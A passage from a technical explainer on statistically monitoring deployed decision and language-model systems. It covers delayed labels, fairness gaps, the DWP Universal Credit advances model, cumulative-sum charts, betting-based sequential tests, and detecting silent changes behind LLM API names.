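| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting estimated accuracy very well when the customers had really changed, but when the records were faulty, it did worse than assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. The fault had set some active customers' activity to zero, and the method treated them like past customers who had stopped listening.

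The researchers therefore recommend recording the faults, for example by marking each record where the link failed. An engineer can then reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes and measure how much it reduces accuracy. In their experiments, handling faulty records separately from changes in the population generally improved the estimates. For the benefits office, the easiest precaution is to count missing and zero values in every field each month, before comparing anything else.

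### Right answers that arrive late or only for some cases

The office would rather track its error rate than its approval rate, but that requires knowing the right answers, some of which arrive late. A lender may learn months after its decision that a borrower has defaulted, and a bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer complains. Recent decisions can therefore look better than old ones because their errors have had less time to surface. The office should compare decisions of the same age, such as the shares of January's and June's refusals that were reversed within three months.

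For other decisions, the correct answer never becomes known. A lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. At the benefits office, appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but people who received money by mistake have no reason to appeal. Suppose that claimants appeal 400 of the 8,000 refusals in a month and win 120 of those appeals. The 30% reversal rate may be higher than the error rate for all refusals, because claimants with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 1.5%, if every refusal that wasn't appealed was right, to 96.5%, if every one of them was wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but appeals alone can't show where in that range the true rate falls.

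Many teams instead watch for changes in the inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes both as common stand-ins for accuracy. But Leest and colleagues cite reports from practitioners that such measures track real losses of accuracy only weakly. A large change may be harmless, and a small one in an important field can do serious damage.

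### Decisions that alter the outcomes

A decision can also change the outcome that the overseer later uses to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can offer a follow-up appointment to patients at high risk. Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without help. If clinicians offer follow-up to 80 of the 100, and it halves their risk, only 24 will return. The algorithm then appears to be right about 24% of the patients it flagged instead of 40%, and it would look even less accurate if clinicians prevented more of the returns.

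Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk and compared six monitoring procedures that corrected for this effect with one that did not. The uncorrected monitor was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, partly because its accuracy figure had already dropped when the algorithm went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the corrected procedures, the most powerful checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients.

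One correction is to assign follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities, and weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of getting the treatment they received. A patient who had a one in five chance of that treatment counts five times. In the simulations, this sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because randomising left fewer of them to observe.

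Whether a claimant met the rules in June doesn't depend on what the system decided, so a benefits office can establish the right answer afterwards by having someone check the claim. It doesn't need to approve claims at random to see what happens, which would be hard to justify. The checker shouldn't see the system's draft, because it might influence their answer. The office should randomly select the claims to check, since appeals and complaints come from an unrepresentative group.

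### Stretching a small number of checks

Newer work tries to get more out of a few checked decisions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with a much larger number of answers from another model. In simplified form,

estimated error rate = machine-judged error rate on unchecked cases + (true error rate − machine-judged error rate) on checked cases

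Suppose a second language model reviews 19,700 of the office's drafts and flags 6% as wrong. People check the other 300, chosen at random, and find errors in 27, or 9%. The second model flags 15 of those 300, or 5%, and 14 of those flags are correct. Because the model misses 13 of the 27 errors, the office adds the four-point difference between 9% and 5% to the model's 6% and estimates an error rate of 10%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the 300 human checks alone. Without the second model, people would have to check more than 500 drafts to get the same precision.

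The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the checked cases correct for its bias. If that model makes the same mistakes as the decision system, the estimate will be little more precise than one based on the office's 300 checks alone. The full method raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate since monitoring began exceeds the highest plausible baseline rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator can limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole period, even though the test runs repeatedly.

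Zhang and colleagues report that their method detects harmful changes sooner and more accurately than earlier ones, including in tests where one language model judged another. Other methods use no checked cases, but they have to assume something about how well the deployed model's stated confidence matches its real accuracy in order to control false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumption is difficult to verify. An office that can check even a few dozen cases a month should probably do so.

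### Why a gap between groups is not proof of unfair treatment

Suppose 20% of group A's claims are complex, compared with 40% of group B's. If the system approves 72% of simple claims and 32% of complex ones from either group, it will approve 64% of group A's claims and 56% of group B's. Both groups' approval rates become 60% when standardised to the office's usual mix, in which 30% of claims are complex, so the eight-point gap comes entirely from the kinds of claim each group sends.

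But the adjustment can also hide unfair treatment. Group B may have more complex claims because the office classifies any claim with foreign payslips as complex. The system may approve few complex claims because it misreads those payslips. The adjusted gap would then be zero even though people with valid foreign payslips were losing money. Before adjusting for a category, the office needs to check a sample of the refusals in that category to see whether the rules justify the lower approval rate.

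Matched pairs avoid the problem of comparing different claims, but they can't replace the comparison of real decisions, because two cases that differ only in the name would get the same decision even if the system misread every foreign payslip.

### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published group statistics for a deployed system. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that each request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest requests to an official, who approves or rejects them.

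DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often officials then rejected the referred requests. DWP counts a referral as correct if officials rejected the request. Each ratio is a group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate, and DWP calls a ratio notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

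| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

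The figure of 49.24 deserves little weight, because people over 65 rarely qualify for Universal Credit and make up only 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling, because the model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet officials rejected a much smaller share of the requests it referred. DWP argues that gaps can arise because fraud isn't evenly spread and because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Many fraudsters posing as people in their late fifties could explain the frequent referrals, but then those referrals should have been correct more often. DWP accepts that for some ages the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it.

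DWP describes the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. That seems too generous, because the model refers couples almost as often as single people, yet a couple's referral is only about a quarter as likely as a single person's to end in a rejection. Checking only whether each ratio is above or below 1 doesn't reveal this difference.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. If the model referred them on weaker evidence, we would expect officials to have approved more of their referred requests, but the correct-referral ratio is close to 1. This is some evidence that the model applies the same standard to both groups, but it isn't conclusive, because a few blatant frauds in one group could raise its average and conceal many weak referrals. The officials' decisions may also be biased. DWP reduces one source of this bias by mixing in randomly chosen requests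 and not telling officials which requests the model referred or how risky it rated them.

Referrals can burden one group more than another even when they are equally accurate for both. Suppose the model refers 1% of UK nationals' requests and officials reject 30% of those. Then 7 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals go through an extra check and turn out to be acceptable. With the published ratios, the figure for non-UK nationals would be 16 in every 1,000. DWP says the median delay for such requests is one day, so the delay is short for most people, though a median doesn't show how long the longest delays are.

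A model can refer foreign nationals more often even if nationality is not an input. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed it confidential information that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct kind of discrimination, but the model still referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so other facts in their claims must be associated with nationality. The published ratio groups all foreign nationals together, so outsiders can't check whether the IMA's reassurance holds for EU citizens.

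Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its optional questions about the others. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's argument that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP's finding of "minimal concerns" can't cover race or sex, though the missing answers don't show that the model discriminates by either. Before launching a system, the benefits office should decide which groups it needs to compare. It should collect the data for those comparisons separately from the claim so that the system can't use it.

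### Checking the cases a model passes over

The advances model also shows how a system can shape its own data. According to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. If officials examined only the requests that the model referred, they would never find the frauds it missed, and a retrained model would miss them again. DWP therefore also sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests. It withholds details of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much this sample influences the model.

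DWP uses the sample to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. It says it combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" for this comparison. If that meant half of each, the sample's rejection rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the raw ratio could not exceed 2. DWP must therefore have sampled the same fraction of each group or weighted the results back to the real mix. Published statistics of this kind should state their weights.

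In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Schofield, the department's top official, wrote that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advances are fraudulent. DWP estimates the loss at between zero and £60 million a year. The model saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that the small saving raises questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. A gap that might be acceptable if the model prevented large losses is harder to defend when the savings are small, and a two-sample test cannot determine how large a gap the savings justify.

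In October 2026 an MP asked for the referral and outcome rates of the AI models used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), broken down by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. Unless officials also review some claims chosen at random, DWP won't know how many incorrect claims that model misses.

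## When a change is large enough for an alarm

A single test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of giving a false alarm if nothing has changed, but repeating the test raises the chance of getting at least one. Suppose the benefits office tests its approval rate every week, and each week's claims are independent of the others. If nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Pooling the claims doesn't solve the problem if the office keeps retesting. If it recalculated its overall approval rate after every claim, and raised an alarm whenever the rate was at least two standard errors from 60%, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

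The office could make each weekly test stricter by dividing the 5% by 52. An alarm would then require a rate at least about 3.3 standard errors from the baseline, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the year. But stricter tests miss more real changes, and testing each week separately can miss a small fall that lasts for months.

How much this matters depends on the number of claims. Suppose the true approval rate falls from 60% to 57%. In one month of 20,000 claims, that is almost nine standard errors, and almost any test will detect it. In the small district, with 200 claims a month, it is less than one. To detect a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ with 80% power at the 5% level, a single test needs

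*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here that is about 2,100 claims, which the district takes more than ten months to send.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Manufacturers have dealt with repeated checks since at least 1931, when Walter Shewhart published his control chart. The chart plots each new figure and signals when one is more than three standard errors from the baseline. If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With one point a month, that is about once in 31 years. But the district's limits would be 49.6% and 70.4%, so the chart would take about five years, on average, to signal a fall to 57%.

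The chart is slow because each point uses only the latest sample. On a *cumulative-sum chart*, as the software company SAS explains in its documentation, each point uses all the samples so far. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual update rule. For a fall, it is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + baseline − *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this month's approval rate and *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance *k* every month keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart signals when the total exceeds a threshold *h*, often four standard errors. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects rises.

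The allowance determines which changes the chart detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that it should be half the change the overseer wants to catch. Among charts with the same average time to a false alarm, this choice detects that change soonest. For a three-point fall, *k* is therefore 1.5 points. In the district, four standard errors is 13.9 points. Seven invented months might go like this:

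| Month | Approval rate | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 55% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 61% | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 54% | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 55% | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 56% | 2.5 | 14.5, alarm |

None of these months comes near Shewhart's lower limit of 49.6%. The alarm comes from several slightly low months close together.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. A standard approximation gives these averages for the district, counting only alarms for a fall:

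| Threshold | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect a fall to 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 7 years | 7 months |
| 4 standard errors | 18 years | 9 months |
| 5 standard errors | 45 years | 12 months |

Raising the threshold lengthens the time to a false alarm much more than it lengthens the delay in detecting a real change, so a cautious threshold adds fairly little delay. SAS lists three ways to choose a threshold: from the average times, from error probabilities, or from the costs of false alarms and late detection. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for these charts and covers both measurements and counts.

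The averages in the table hold only if the office knows the baseline rate and how much it varies. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran cumulative-sum charts on gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients, for 16 diseases. Whether a chart failed depended much more on which random set of patients it tracked than on the disease. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients doesn't carry over to another. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals, but it is a good reason for the benefits office to set each district's threshold from that district's own records.

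A fixed alarm threshold may become unsuitable if the system or its users keep changing. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a cumulative-sum chart with limits that change over time, and says this controls false alarms even when developers keep updating the algorithm.

An average can also hide early false alarms. A chart that gives a false alarm in its first month half the time, and otherwise runs for 479 months before giving one, averages 240 months. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that one family of methods prevents this, because with a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* observations is at most *t*/*b*. These methods come from a way of testing that treats each new case as a bet.

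### Testing by betting

Imagine a gambler who suspects that the approval rate has fallen below 60%. She starts with $1 and bets everything she has on each claim in turn. Let *x* be 1 if the system approves the claim and 0 if it refuses. After each claim, her money is multiplied by

1 + λ(*x* − 0.6)

She must choose λ before she sees the decision. With λ = −0.125, each refusal multiplies her money by 1.075 and each approval multiplies it by 0.95. If the approval rate is still 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1.075, which is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the rate has fallen, refusals come more often and her money tends to grow.

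The office raises an alarm when she has 1/α dollars, which is $20 for an α of 5%. In a fair game, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If it were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and would end with more than her starting $1 on average, which no fair game allows. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. The limit holds over the whole sequence of claims, so the office can check after each one, for as long as it likes, without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

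If the true rate is 57%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 1,600 claims on average. That takes the district eight months and the whole office two to three days. A single test that also checked only for falls would need about 1,660 claims for 80% power, so continuous checking adds little delay here. But the number of claims needed varies a lot, and about a quarter of the time the alarm would take more than 2,100.

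The office and the district need the same number of claims to detect a given fall, so about the same number of people are affected before the alarm. With a three-point fall, about 48 people lose an approval in 1,600 claims, whether that takes three days or eight months. Smaller falls affect more people before the alarm. A one-point fall takes about 14,400 claims to detect, even with the best λ for a fall of that size, and by then about 144 people have lost an approval.

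The office doesn't know how far the rate will fall, so it can't choose the best λ in advance, but it can adjust λ as claims come in, using only the earlier ones. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), the bet gets larger when the running average is far from the limit, and larger still when the observations vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed the method for any quantity with known upper and lower limits, which would include the system's scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions.

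### Betting on a gap between groups

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to test whether a system treats two groups differently. The auditor takes one decision from each group at a time and multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(decision for group A − decision for group B). If both groups have the same approval rate, the expected stake stays the same. The average number of pairs needed to detect a gap in approval rates grows roughly with 1/gap², so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

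The researchers tested the method on three datasets. A model that predicted credit-card defaults had a 3.4-point gap between people with and without a university education. A model that predicted public insurance coverage from US census data had a nine-point gap between people with and without eye problems. The third model used simulated health-insurance records, and its average predicted risk was 23.5% for men and 17.4% for women. In each case, the researchers compared only people with the same true outcome, so an office using the method would need to know the true outcomes.

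Experiments on the credit and census data compared betting with two ways of repeating an ordinary test on successive batches. Repeating the test at the same significance level each time gave far too many false alarms. It was occasionally faster than betting, but only when its false alarm rate was above 50%. Halving the significance level after every batch made the test much slower. Betting kept false alarms within the permitted rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given false alarm rate.

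Chugg and colleagues also used a fair version of the census model for 400 steps and then switched to the unfair one. All the methods took longer to detect the unfairness. Betting's false alarm rate stayed within the limit, while the rate for the test with the halving levels sometimes exceeded 10%. On the insurance records, betting also worked when the auditor sampled some regions more heavily than others, as long as the bets corrected for this. The researchers deliberately compared betting only with repeated fixed-size tests, so the experiments don't show that it beats a well-designed cumulative-sum chart.

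If the auditor's testing budget runs out before the stake reaches $20, the auditor can raise an alarm at random, with a probability equal to the stake divided by $20. A stake of $10, for example, gives a 50% chance of an alarm. This refinement keeps the false alarm rate within 5%, but it is harder to recommend because a benefits office might struggle to explain an alarm that depended on a random draw.

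Later work has focused on error rates and on using fewer labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) surveys this work, including methods for models that adapt while in use. Alarms can still come long after a change. At step 200 of one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer, and its true error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their combination of human and machine checks raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method without the machine checks.

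### Bets that restart

A gambler who bets against a system that is working properly usually loses most of her money. After a year in the district with approvals steady at 60% and λ at −0.125, she would typically have about one cent left. If the rate then fell to 57%, she would need about 4,000 more claims, or 20 months instead of eight, to reach $20. Adjusting λ reduces her losses because she bets less when she sees no sign of a fall, but a long quiet period can still delay the alarm.

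Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation and adding up all the bets. The total is easy to update:

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

*L*ₙ is the latest multiplier, 0.95 or 1.075 in the example. A bet that began just before the fall has lost almost nothing, so the total responds quickly however long the quiet period was. But if new bets keep starting, one will eventually win by luck. The guarantee therefore changes from a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm to an average of at least *b* observations before one, where *b* is the threshold.

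A threshold of 20 would guarantee the district only 20 claims, or about three days, between false alarms. To get at least 20 years between them, the office needs a threshold of 48,000. With that threshold, it would detect a fall to 57% after about 2,100 claims on average, or nearly 11 months. By Ramdas's formula, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 2,400/48,000, or 5%.

The cumulative-sum chart did about as well, with an average of 18 years between false alarms and a nine-month delay. The advantage of the restarted bets is that their guarantee holds as long as each claim's chance of approval, given all the earlier claims, is at least 60%, even if the claims aren't independent or the approval rate varies. A larger share of complex claims would break that condition without any change in the system, so the office should bet against the usual rate for each kind of claim,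 72% or 32%, rather than the overall 60%.

To show how few assumptions the method needs, Shin and colleagues applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and set the average time to a false alarm to at least 1,000 games. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

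Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used restarted monitors on a problem closer to the benefits office's. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A model that predicts early repayment will underestimate the total, even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu monitored the total and the ranking separately. One monitor tracked the overall level of early repayments. The others took the number each month as given and checked whether the scores still predicted *which* loans would be repaid early.

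The data covered 1.3 million US mortgages, and the test period ran from January 2016 to August 2025. The level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. In April 2018, a restarted monitor of the scores signalled that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative. The formal guarantee for this monitor is weak, since it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. But when Xu simulated the same months with no change in the scores' predictive strength, only about 2% of runs for the unchanged model gave an alarm, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

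Xu also examined monthly AUROC, which monitoring dashboards commonly show. For the retrained model, simulations that held predictive strength constant reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC during the test period. An analyst who investigated every dip would have spent much of their time on ones caused by chance or by changes in the mix of loans.

### Hundreds of monitors

Suppose the benefits office tracks six statistics in each of 50 districts. If it tests all 300 at the 5% level every month, it will get about 15 false alarms a month. The simplest remedy is to multiply the betting threshold by 300, from $20 to $6,000, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all 300 to 5%. Because the stakes grow by multiplication, the delay increases much less than the threshold. Detecting a fall to 57% would take about 4,700 claims instead of 1,600, but that is still nearly two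 years of claims in the small district.

The office may be willing to accept some false alarms if most alarms are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep it below a limit *q*, the office can use a procedure called e-BH. It ranks its *K* monitors by their stakes, finds the largest number *j* for which the *j*th highest stake is at least *K*/(*jq*), and raises alarms for the top *j* monitors. With 300 monitors and a limit of 10%, one monitor needs a stake of at least $3,000 to raise an alarm alone, but ten monitors can raise alarms together with at least $300 each. This suits a decision system because a faulty new version will often affect many districts at once. e-BH is one of the procedures that Dolin and colleagues recommend for hospitals that monitor many features and patient groups.

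Every restarted monitor will eventually give a false alarm, so if nothing ever changes and the office waits for its first alarm, all its discoveries at that point will be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no such monitor can avoid this, however rare its false alarms are. They therefore let the limit on the false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. If the office wants a rate of at most 10% over an average of two years, its monthly allowance is 0.1/24. With monthly updates, a monitor must then reach a total of 72,000 to raise an alarm alone, while ten monitors can raise alarms together if each reaches 7,200.

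The method doesn't require the monitors to be independent, and they may not be, because one claimant's decision can count towards several figures. But each monitor's guarantee has to hold even when the overseer uses information from the other monitors to decide when to stop. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, the method detected more of the real changes, and detected them sooner, than a cumulative-sum method adjusted for time.

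An office that only wants to know whether anything has changed can average all 300 stakes and keep the threshold for a single monitor. If a fault affects most districts, the average will rise quickly. But it won't show which districts to investigate, and a fault in one small district will barely move it.

### The smallest deviation worth an alarm

When a system decides many cases, statistical significance alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm, so Dolin and colleagues' test includes a tolerance. The benefits office decides 240,000 claims a year, which gives its approval rate for the year a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A lasting fall of 0.3 points would be statistically significant, but it would mean only 60 fewer approvals a month out of 12,000, and a slight change in the claims could easily cause it. If officials investigate several such alarms and find nothing, they may stop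 taking alarms seriously.

Dolin and colleagues want the tolerance to depend on the application, so in medicine it would reflect what loss of accuracy is clinically meaningful. For benefits, the agency that answers for wrong refusals should probably set the tolerance after hearing from claimants' representatives. The vendor can advise on what is technically achievable, but it has an interest in a wide tolerance. The agency might also set different limits for rises and falls, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for rent.

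Whoever monitors a system should set the tolerance before seeing the figures, because someone who already knows that the gap is 2.8 points can choose a tolerance of three to avoid an alarm. Xu registered the tolerances and hypotheses before downloading the loan records.

The office can then build the tolerance into the test. If it accepts a fall of up to two points, the gambler bets against a rate of 58% instead of 60%. When the test is for a gap between groups, either group could be ahead, so Chugg and colleagues run two games at once, one for each direction. Each game starts with $1, and the threshold doubles from $20 to $40.

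A tolerance makes detection much slower, because only the part of the deviation beyond it counts as evidence. A fall to 57% is now only one point past the limit, so the average number of claims needed to detect it rises from 1,600 to about 14,600. The whole office receives that many in about three weeks, but the district would need six years.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty near a limit. They tested models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points for the gap between men and women. The auditor sent one case at a time and stopped when the evidence was strong enough either way, or after at most 4,000 cases. They ran each audit 20 times. In each row below, the model broke the limit, and the first and last rows show the same model on two measures:

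| Data and measure | True gap | Average cases used | Audits that found the violation | Inconclusive audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all people | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 | 0 |
| US census survey, all people | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 | 5 |
| Adult, high earners only | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 | 16 |

Access to the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, reduced the average number of cases for the census survey from 2,349 to 708. This access made little difference in the last row. A test that used every available case in that row got the right answer in all 20 runs, whereas stopping early saved some effort but usually left the auditor without an answer.

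An inconclusive audit doesn't show that a system is within its tolerance, so the benefits office should decide in advance what it will do if the district's monitor raises no alarm. Waiting six years for an alarm would be unreasonable, and accepting a higher false alarm rate wouldn't shorten the wait much. The office would do better to resend its old probes and have people check a sample of the district's decisions.

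## Detecting a change in the model behind a service

Many decision systems send each case to a language model run by another company, which can replace or alter the model without telling its customers. If a new model caused the fall in the small district's approvals, the office can test the model directly, often within a day, instead of waiting years for an alarm.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

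*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine model developers disclose about changes to their services. All nine use dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one covered by the developer's published safety tests.

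Some silent changes do harm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

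Dated version names are meant to prevent such surprises. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using the same account and settings throughout. Each of the 69,600 responses they collected came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that produced the answer.

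| Model | Date in the name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 19% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 15% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10% | 129 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7% | 223 |

Even the most stable dated model name had 37 fingerprints in two months, so an auditor can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a system is still the one they tested. A new fingerprint doesn't show that the answers have changed, either. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it might change whenever a request goes to different machines. The office has to look at the model's output to find out whether it behaves differently.

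### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates a score *z* for every token it knows, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the choice of token more random, and at zero the service takes the token with the highest score. Setting the temperature to zero and comparing later answers with a stored one does not reliably detect a change in the model, because the scores themselves vary slightly from one request to the next.

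The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the service is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced much of the variation to this batching. The same batch can give the same result every time, but customers can't choose whose requests share a batch with theirs. The number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic also matter, according to research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

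Most tokens are unaffected. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two top scores are almost equal, a difference in the last digit can change which token the service picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too. The benefits office's system could approve a borderline claim at noon and refuse the same claim at midnight without any change to the model. A useful test therefore has to compare many answers with many earlier ones, and measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary.

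### Comparing samples of text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured simple features of generated texts, such as length, emotional tone and variety of words, and compared samples with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. With 8,800 texts in each sample, several features clearly separated the five older OpenAI models they tried. Partial changes were harder to detect. With 22,000 texts in each sample, a test based on how predictable the texts were to a separate model detected a difference of four percentage points in the share of texts from a second model, but not a difference of one.

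*Model equality testing* needs far fewer texts because it compares answers to the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed it, using maximum mean discrepancy and treating two answers as similar if they had the same characters in the same positions. They audited companies that serve Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that define a model) are public. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a third of the *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) deviated from those weights.

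Comparing characters can exaggerate trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the character-comparison test flagged one provider's Mistral model in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

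Their own *rank-based uniformity test* requires a trusted copy of the model that the auditor can run, so it works only for models with published weights:

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. Score all 101 answers. The score reflects how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each token in the answer stood.
3. Calculate the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. This share is the answer's rank.
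4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's answers. With the *n* ranks in order from smallest to largest, the test calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

For 100 prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The further the real ranks lie from these values, the larger ω² becomes.

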